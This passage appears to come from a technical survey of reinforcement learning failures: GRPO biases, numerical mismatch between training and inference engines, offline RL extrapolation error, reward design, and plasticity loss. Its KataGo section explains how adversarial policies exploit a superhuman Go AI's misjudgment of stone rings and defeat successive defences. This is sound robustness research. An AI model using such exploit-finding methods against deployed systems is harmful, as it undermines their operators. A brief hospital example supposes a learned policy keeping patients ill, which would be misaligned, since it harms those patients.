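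Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, removes the divisions by answer length and by the group's standard deviation. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on MATH questions with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Training the same model with Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter. Accuracy was similar, so the measured benefit was mainly fewer wasted tokens.

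*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, instead divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the group. All tokens in a group then have the same weight per unit of advantage, though tokens in a group of long answers still have less weight than tokens in a group of short ones.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

If rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of a group's answers is right, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the advantages by it doubles them when four of eight answers are right, but roughly triples them when one or seven are. The update therefore gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the factor is up to about 10 when only one answer in a group of 64 to 128 is right.

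For large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the quantity that this training raises. Apart from clipping, it is the average of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

instead of the average of p. On this scale, raising one question's success rate from 0% to 1% counts as much as raising another's from 45% to 55%. Training can therefore prefer a policy with lower average accuracy even though every score is right.

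Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer wants. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) deliberately enlarges the advantages of correct answers to hard questions. DAPO's dynamic sampling shifts weight away from hard questions. It discards groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and samples more questions until the batch is full. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this concentrates training on questions of medium difficulty, because hard and easy ones are most likely to be discarded.

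### Likely answers and clipping

Training can also reinforce some correct answers to a question more than others. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a language model to write proofs in Lean, where a program checks every step, so the reward was reliable. They ranked sampled proofs by their probability under the starting model and checked which correct ones the training algorithm, GRPO, had made more likely. GRPO favoured proofs that were already likely and almost never raised the probability of the rarest. The trained model did better than the starting model with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse when both had many more attempts.

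He and colleagues attribute the bias toward likely answers to the optimizer, because GRPO's objective does not favour them. One of their remedies reduces the reward for the most likely correct proof by 25% and for rarer correct proofs by less. In effect, this makes the reward less accurate to compensate for a biased update. The other remedy makes two passes over each batch instead of one.

| Training method | Theorems proved during training, of 9,600 |
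|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes | 8,008 |
| GRPO, lower reward for likely proofs | 8,023 |
| Both remedies | 8,065 |

The runs with remedies also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, but that penalty alone did not substantially improve results with many attempts. Lowering the reward for likely proofs slightly reduced success with one or two attempts.

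The second pass helps because of clipping. With the usual limit of 20%, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once its probability reaches 1.2 times its value at sampling. Likely proofs reach this limit first, so the remaining steps act on the rare proofs.

Clipping can also slow the rise in a rare token's probability. In DAPO's example, a limit of 20% per batch stops a token with a probability of 0.01 at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. At that rate, the rare token needs at least 22 batches to reach 50%. DAPO raises the upper limit to 28%, which cuts the minimum to 16 batches. Jin and colleagues found that raising the limit can also prevent entropy collapse.

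In *DAPO*, the higher limit raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. All the changes together raised it from 30% to 50%, including 1 point from the new length weighting and 8 from dynamic sampling. The size of each contribution may depend on the order in which the researchers added the changes. Another 6 of the 20 points came from ignoring answers cut off at the length limit. The program had penalized these answers even when their reasoning was sound, so this gain came from fixing a reward error.

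### Two programs with different probabilities

Developers normally use two programs for this kind of training. An inference engine, such as vLLM, samples answers quickly, and a training engine computes the gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they add numbers in different orders, so rounding makes their results differ. In BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1, because each sum rounds back down. Adding 0.003 to 0.003 first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078. FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, gives about 1.0059 in either order.

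Let μ be the policy that the inference engine computes and π the one that the training engine computes. The update then follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\,[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

although the policy gradient formula requires answers sampled from π. Researchers call such data off-policy. The mismatch also matters after training, because the updates improve π but users receive answers from μ.

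Small differences can compound over a long answer. If one engine made every token 0.1% more likely than the other did, it would make a 5,000-token answer about 148 times more likely, though actual errors partly cancel. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, prove an upper limit on the gradient error, and this limit grows with the square of the answer's length. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, measured the mismatch over whole answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found it about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

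The probabilities that the training and inference engines assign to a token differ little on average, but for a few tokens they differ enormously. In an example from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the inference engine's top choice for the next token after "The problem states" was "that", while the training engine's was a colon. In the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens became less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one.

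### Collapse with a correct verifier

To test whether the mismatch alone can ruin training, the same researchers built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. With vLLM, the training reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534.

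In GRPO runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. A common measure of how far the policy had moved still looked normal during the first decline. These experiments are the best evidence that numerical mismatch can cause a collapse, because nothing else differed between the runs.

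The standard remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each update by π/μ so that text that the inference engine samples too often counts for less. The ratio can cover a single token or the whole answer. A few ratios are very large, so most methods cap them or discard the affected tokens or answers.

Qi and colleagues compared such remedies in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat. They used 1,460 MATH problems that their model initially solved in 20% to 80% of attempts. A model trained with a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them.

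| Method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapse |
| GRPO, capped weight per token | BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapse |
| GRPO, weight per answer, extreme answers discarded | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient, weight per answer | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

Qi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the precision of BF16. Using 32-bit numbers for inference and BF16 for training also prevented collapse but made inference nearly three times slower.

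### Conflicting results on the remedies

Later experiments complicate that conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base in a run that collapsed at about step 300. In their comparison, only capping each token's weight prevented collapse, although the same method had failed for Qi and colleagues. They also report that switching to FP16 was not enough. The mismatch grew during training along with the noise in the gradient, and a learning rate ten times lower suppressed the mismatch. They therefore concluded that training amplifies the problem. In their runs, average answer length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100, well before the collapse. They use this jump to decide when to start lowering the learning rate, which stabilized models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

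*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers three mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts, so a tiny numerical difference can change which experts process it. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, over three runs.

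| Remedy | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Exact weight per token | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Fixed cap of 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Cap that depends on the token's probability | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

FP16 made almost no difference here, although Qi and colleagues had found that it stabilized training of a mixture-of-experts model too. Even with finer rounding, the two engines can still choose different experts. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) adds that differences in low-level code and in how the engines divide work among processors contribute as much as precision does.

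The last row is Yu and colleagues' own method. They observed that the same numerical disagreement changes the ratio much less when a token is nearly certain, so a single cap treats tokens inconsistently. Their cap is 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability for the token. This gives a cap of about 3.1 at p = 0.1 and 1.2 at p = 0.9. Some of the method's leads over the others are no larger than the variation between runs.

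A badly chosen correction can do more damage than the mismatch it is meant to fix. With a fixed cap of 1.13, which affected about as many tokens as the paper's own method, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B's average score fell to 8.9%, below the 28.9% it scored before any reinforcement learning.

### What current practice has fixed

Developers can remove the length bias by changing a few lines of code, and Qi and colleagues already used a version of GRPO without it. But the bias remains in the GRPO formula that Yu and colleagues used in September 2026, which divides by each answer's length. Raising the clipping limit is also easy, but it only loosens the restriction on rare tokens. Researchers still disagree about how much weight hard questions should get, and the remedies for the bias towards likely answers have drawbacks.

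Tools for reducing the numerical mismatch are now widely available. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, note that VeRL has included their method for discarding mismatched answers since version 0.6.0. Swift, another training framework, has a similar filter that is off by default, according to its documentation. In the VeXact experiments, combining a per-token cap with rejecting whole answers came close to the results without mismatch, but the researchers could use those results to judge their settings. Exact agreement between the engines reduces speed, and DeepSeek has tried to limit this slowdown with faster code for its V4 model. As of June 2026, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, still described this kind of training as fragile.

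None of these fixes changes how GRPO assigns credit within an answer. Even with unbiased weights and identical engines, GRPO gives a mistake in a correct answer the same advantage as the step that solved the problem.

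## Data and situations that training does not cover

Even an update without bias or rounding errors reflects only the situations and actions in the training data. Elsewhere, the policy's behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates. A fixed dataset often leaves out some actions because nobody tried them during collection, and a policy that produces its own data may have too little data from situations it rarely reaches.

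### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on existing records, without collecting new data. Developers use it where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Each record contains a state s, the action a taken in that state, the reward r and the next state s′. All the recorded rewards can be correct.

Many offline methods build on Q-learning, which learns a value function Q(s, a). This is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each record, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

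$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The reward r comes from the data, but the second term is the network's own estimate. The maximum covers all possible actions a′, including actions that never appear in the data for state s′. The network can only extrapolate the values of those actions from similar cases.

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth exactly 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54. Now add an action that is covered by the data, is worth 1, and is estimated correctly. In 82% of cases, at least one untried action has a higher estimate, so a policy that picks the highest estimate gets 0 instead of 1.

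The error then spreads because the inflated maximum becomes part of the target for the preceding state. If every state adds an error of this size, the overestimate approaches 1.54/(1 − γ), which is 154 when γ is 0.99.

When a policy can act during training, overestimates of an action's value tend to get corrected. The policy tries the action, receives a lower reward than predicted, and the estimate falls. When it learns from a fixed dataset, it collects no new data that could correct the estimate.

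### The same data, a worse policy

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error and showed how badly it can harm learning. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a value network and a policy network that chooses actions with high estimated value. Their task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot must move forward without falling.

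The experiments used three kinds of data to train offline agents. The first was a million steps recorded while an ordinary DDPG agent trained, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety. The second was a million steps from an agent that had already learned the task. The third came from an ordinary agent as it trained, while an offline agent learned from the same records without choosing any of the actions.

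In all three experiments, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. The side-by-side experiment is the most informative because the offline agent did far worse in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and data. With the expert's data, the offline agent soon came to prefer actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates grew without limit.

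Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the dataset B contains for that state:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a':\,(s',a')\in B}Q(s',a')$$

This version of Q-learning provably finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the one that collected the data. The proof requires a finite task in which an action always has the same result in a given state, and records that form unbroken sequences.

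Actions in Hopper are continuous, so the same action almost never occurs twice. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore built Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a second network to propose actions similar to the recorded ones, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ was the only algorithm to match or beat the data-collecting policy in all their tests, including one where the demonstrator had acted at random 30% of the time. On clean expert data, though, imitating the expert worked best.

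The problem also occurs when there are only a few possible actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested offline algorithms on Atari games, using data from a single policy for each game. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy. A version of BCQ for discrete actions did better than all the existing algorithms.

### How much the data must cover

Theorists measure the gap between a dataset and the best policy with a concentrability coefficient:

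$$C=\sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi^\star}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here d is how often the best policy π* enters state s and takes action a, and μ is how often that pair appears in the data. The coefficient C is the largest factor by which the data underrepresent anything the best policy does. If the best policy spends 10% of its steps on a manoeuvre that makes up 0.1% of the data, C is at least 100. If the data leave out a single necessary step, C is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best policy's in every such task. The coverage coefficient of Foster and colleagues is the same kind of ratio, with a base model in place of the dataset.

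A finite C requires the data to include the best policy's actions, but not the bad actions that policy avoids. The algorithm therefore needs another way to avoid actions missing from the data. Most later methods use pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of anything the data barely cover. One method for small tasks subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the estimated value of an action that occurs n times. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) builds a penalty into the value estimates, and other methods penalize the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour.

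In the example with ten worthless actions, subtracting 3 from every untried action's estimate reduces the chance of choosing one from 82% to about 0.03%. But if one of them were really worth 2, twice as much as the recorded action, the policy would choose it only about 2% of the time. Pessimism keeps the policy from choosing actions whose value is overestimated, but it also makes the policy miss good actions that are not in the data.

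### Good policies from wrong rewards

Pessimism can influence a policy so strongly that the rewards hardly matter. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the correct rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on robot movement and manipulation tasks.

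On several Hopper datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards did better than the policy that collected the data, and in a few cases better than policies trained on the correct rewards. Policies trained to minimize the true reward still kept the robot upright and moving.

Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world that contains a key (worth +1) and lava (worth −1). Recordings that touched the lava stopped early, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm treats whatever follows the end of a short recording as bad, so it learns to stay within the recorded situations for as long as possible, which it can only do by going to the key. All three wrong rewards led to the same successful policy. Hopper recordings likewise end when the robot falls, so long recordings are mostly good ones.

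The effect depends on the data and the algorithm. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate which behavior is good, and training on them with wrong rewards mostly produced policies no better than imitation. Wrong rewards were also more harmful with varied datasets, because these contained both good and bad ways of staying within the data. CQL, a pessimistic algorithm, still failed with wrong rewards on almost all datasets for another walking robot.

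These experiments show that an algorithm can score highly on an offline benchmark without learning from the rewards. Li and colleagues also warn that the data can favour behaviour the designer does not want, in which case even correct rewards may not produce a good policy. Suppose a hospital's records end when a patient recovers, and the algorithm treats the end of a record as unknown. If it is strongly pessimistic about the unknown, it could favour treatments that keep patients ill.

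### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

A policy that generates its own data can try any action, but it may still have little experience of some situations. The best-documented example is KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, which learns by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. The result of each game follows from the rules, so the training signal is exact.

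In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network but not see its parameters. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

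In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. Another adversary, trained against the repaired KataGo, lures the program into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This cyclic adversary won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where KataGo needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

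KataGo's failure is not a case of goal misgeneralization, because KataGo still plays to win. It misjudges who is winning.

Other programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. These rates are low, but a player as weak as the adversary should win almost no games. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

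### Why KataGo misjudges rings

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested an explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points of the board. A simple way to count a group's liberties in such a network is for each stone to add its own liberties to the totals from its neighbours and pass the result on. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can circulate and include the same liberties repeatedly, so a group that is about to die can look safe. In many test positions, breaking the ring corrected KataGo's evaluation, even when the small group inside stayed surrounded.

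Wu estimates that large rings of this kind matter in fewer than 0.1% of normal games. A counting rule that fails on them is right more than 99.9% of the time, so training only weakly favors replacing it with a more complicated one. He was more than 70% confident that the combination of convolution and scarce data was the main reason for the flaw.

Self-play does not make up for the scarcity, because both players are copies with the same flaw. A position that would expose the flaw arises only if one copy creates it, and a copy that misjudges the ring does not rate the moves that lead to it as advantageous. A flaw that decides one self-play game in a million also barely changes the average win rate, but an opponent who knows about it can use it to win every game.

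### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, 0.08% of self-play games in KataGo's training run started from positions with rings already on the board. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after further training against the improved network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

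Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a network whose layers can directly connect distant points of the board. The table shows how ring attacks did against each defence. The result for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, by the research organization FAR.AI.

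| Defence | Attacking program | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
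| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program lost to some new attack, but the defences helped. The new adversary in the table took less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, but it rarely won once that program searched more. The original attack, by contrast, still worked against the undefended KataGo at ten million visits.

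The vision transformer also loses, so the weakness does not require convolution. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore certain positions. But *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in a convolutional network trained only on a million games between human amateurs. The original adversary beat that network in 70% of games that started from ring positions. Large rings are rare in human games too, so scarce data explains both results better than self-play does.

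ResTNet mixes convolutional and transformer layers. After training on the same human games, it lost only 24% of the time, which suggests that architecture affects how well a network generalizes from the few rings in its training data. However, the researchers tested it only against the existing adversary. Tseng and colleagues found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against, but that defense is difficult when the attacker can adapt.

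According to KataGo's training site, the project released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and began moving self-play to them in August. They are stronger and more efficient than the earlier models, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer lost games too, so there is little reason to expect the change alone to remove the weakness.

### Questions without an answer

Language models can develop a similar gap when every training question has an answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer.

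On a solvable problem, a guess that is right with probability p earns p on average, while a refusal earns 0. Training therefore makes refusals rarer. The training data contains no questions where refusing is right, such as one that asks for the average of some numbers without giving them. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it refused 8%, and the other three models refused 1% or fewer.

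The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model, o3-mini, had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The model received a reward of 1 on these problems only if it refused to answer. The table compares models trained with and without the replacements.

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
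|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

Humans wrote both sets of unanswerable questions, so what three of the models learned carried over to questions that o3-mini had not edited. The smallest model did not refuse reliably until 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. Replacing only 1% of the problems had little effect on any model, while replacing 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%. With 10% replaced, accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, a competition set of only 40 problems, and by at most 5 points on the easier GSM8K and MATH-500.

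The 99% refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions is harder to interpret, because all the answerable test questions were mathematical. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that recognizes unanswerable factual questions from one that refuses factual questions in general. Training may also have rewarded some unjustified refusals, because about 13% of the problems o3-mini edited failed a manual check.

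Shi and colleagues' remedy produced a large rise in refusals by adding questions on which refusing was correct. On solvable problems, wrong answers and refusals still both earned 0. That scoring is itself an error if the designer considers a confident wrong answer worse than an admission of ignorance, and Shi and colleagues partly blame rewards that fail to discourage overconfidence. Subtracting 1 for a wrong answer would make refusing the better choice whenever p, the probability of answering correctly, is below 50%.

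### Whether more data closes the gaps

Adding training examples closes a gap only as far as the network generalizes from them. In the mathematics experiment, training on artificially damaged problems led most of the models to refuse flawed problems written by humans as well. In Go, training on some rings of stones did not protect KataGo against others that look almost the same to a human.

KataGo's developer explains in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board* why rings are hard to cover in training. They vary in size, in how solidly their stones connect, in how many liberties each group has, and in whether the group inside can survive. These features combine into an enormous number of cases. Ordinary fights are similarly varied, but self-play covers them reasonably well because they come up all the time. An adversary needs to find only one ring that KataGo misjudges and has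 no reason to reveal the others.

Closing one gap can also lead attackers to an unrelated one. Tseng and colleagues found a "gift" attack against the December 2023 network that uses no ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though more search weakened it. KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the repetition rule changes, probably because the rule almost never affects the result. The flaw may well predate KataGo's training on rings.

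Tseng and colleagues still think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find them. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. They suggest generating attacks with less computation, training against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of the same program, and letting a deployed program keep learning while an attacker probes it.

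## Limits of the learner

Even with good data and sound updates, training can fail because of limits in the learner. It may plan too few steps ahead, lack memory or information that the task requires, or have lost some of its ability to learn. For such a learner, a reward that exactly matches what the designer wants is not always the best one to train on.

### Food beyond the horizon

Suppose an agent stands at the closed end of a corridor, five steps from some food. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the food and 0 for anything else. The agent knows where the food is and how its moves work, but it compares only plans of three moves. All eight sequences of left and right moves score 0 because none reaches the food, so the agent chooses at random.

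If the agent stays in place when it tries to move into the closed end, it needs six random moves on average to get within three steps of the food. It then walks straight there, for an average total of nine moves instead of five. With the food 50 steps away, the random part alone takes 2,256 moves on average.

Now let the agent also receive 0.1 for each step towards the food and −0.1 for each step away. Three steps towards the food score 0.3, more than any other plan, so the agent goes straight there from any distance. This bonus is potential-based shaping, so it would not change the best route for an agent that could plan the whole way.

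A short horizon does more harm when there is a small reward nearby. Suppose the true reward also includes 0.01 for each step spent at the closed end. The agent then stays there, because staying earns 0.03 over three moves, more than any other plan. In a 20-step attempt it collects 0.2, although walking to the food would have earned 1.

### The optimal reward problem

A reward usually has two functions: it measures how well an agent did, and it guides what the agent does. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. Let h be the full history of a run and U(h) its total true reward. Let G(R) be a given agent when reward R guides it. The optimal reward is then

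$$R_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim G(R)}\,[U(h)]$$

If the set of candidates 𝓡 includes the true reward, an agent guided by the optimal reward does at least as well, measured by the true reward, as one guided by the true reward itself. Which reward is optimal depends on both the agent and the environment, and the designer still needs the true reward to judge the candidates. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) takes the older approach of finding the best program that a limited machine can run. The optimal reward problem can keep the program fixed and change only its reward.

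In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested the idea with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The true reward is 1 per worm eaten. The bird sometimes has to plan eight steps ahead to reach a worm.

The alternative reward combined a weight for eating with a bonus for any action the bird had not recently taken in the same place. The bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, the researchers searched for the best weights by simulating the bird.

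At depth 0 the bird moved at random, so its reward made no difference. At depth 8 or more, the bird could always plan as far as the worm, and the true reward was already optimal. At depths in between, the other reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as two or more extra steps of planning would have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a different reward. If so, a designer who can use a more capable agent may not need a different reward.

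In three further experiments, the bird could plan without limit but had other weaknesses. In the first, it could not see the worm from a distance or remember where it had already looked. In the second, it could not tell two neighbouring places in a dark room apart. In the third, a fan blew it away from the worm, and its model of the world could not represent how the wind depended on the worm's position.

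| Task | Worms per 1,000 steps, true reward | Best alternative reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 0.0086 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Fan | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

The comparison agent in the first row keeps track of where it has looked, and in the other two rows it takes the best route around the obstacle. With the true reward, the bird with the hidden worm found far fewer worms than random movement, which found 6 per 1,000 steps. The bird in the dark room environment kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best alternative reward penalized places where the model's predictions had been wrong, so the bird went around the room.

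A single set of rounded weights worked almost as well as the best weights in both the dark-room and fan tasks, so the gains did not depend on exact tuning. But these worlds are tiny, and the researchers could simulate the bird with many candidate rewards. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) notes that such exhaustive search does not scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh proposed adjusting the reward gradually while the agent runs.

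### Networks that stop learning

A learner can also become limited during training. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an algorithm that stores experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly. They let one agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million further steps. They call this primacy bias, an agent's tendency to overfit its first experiences in a way that damages the rest of its learning.

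Bad early behaviour also produces bad data, which could have caused the failure. To test this, the researchers gave a new agent with random parameters the replay buffer of an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step. The new agent learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The data and rewards were therefore good enough, but the old network could not learn from them.

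This test suggests a remedy, which is to periodically reset the last layers of the network, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping the replay buffer. On a set of robot control tasks, resets raised one algorithm's average score from 501 to 656, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and another's from 569 to 762. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurt performance.

Primacy bias concerns early data, but networks can also lose the ability to learn after long training on changing data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of picture apart. All labels came from a standard dataset, and later tasks were no harder than earlier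 ones. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

In another test, the researchers added new classes of pictures five at a time and compared the network with one they retrained from scratch at each stage. Earlier training helped at first but hurt after 40 classes. With all 100 classes, the original network's accuracy was 5% lower than the retrained one's.

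The most severe case was in reinforcement learning, where a simulated ant learned to walk with PPO in an environment that never changed. Its performance rose for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most units in the network had become dormant, meaning they were almost always inactive. In a common type of network, a unit that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so feedback can't directly reactivate it.

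Dohare and colleagues' main remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a few of the least-used units new random incoming weights during training. It sets their outgoing weights to zero so that they do not disturb what the network has already learned. In the test with 100 classes, continual backpropagation replaced about one unit per 200 updates in the last layer, and the handicap disappeared. A penalty on large weights also helped in many tasks, but for the ant it kept the weights too small for the policy to reliably produce good behaviour. Several popular techniques, including the Adam optimizer, made the loss of plasticity worse.

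### Does this happen in language models?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn. After each cycle, they measured how fast a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models improved more slowly on Vietnamese after enough training, and smaller ones declined sooner. If P is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary, the decline began after about

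$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

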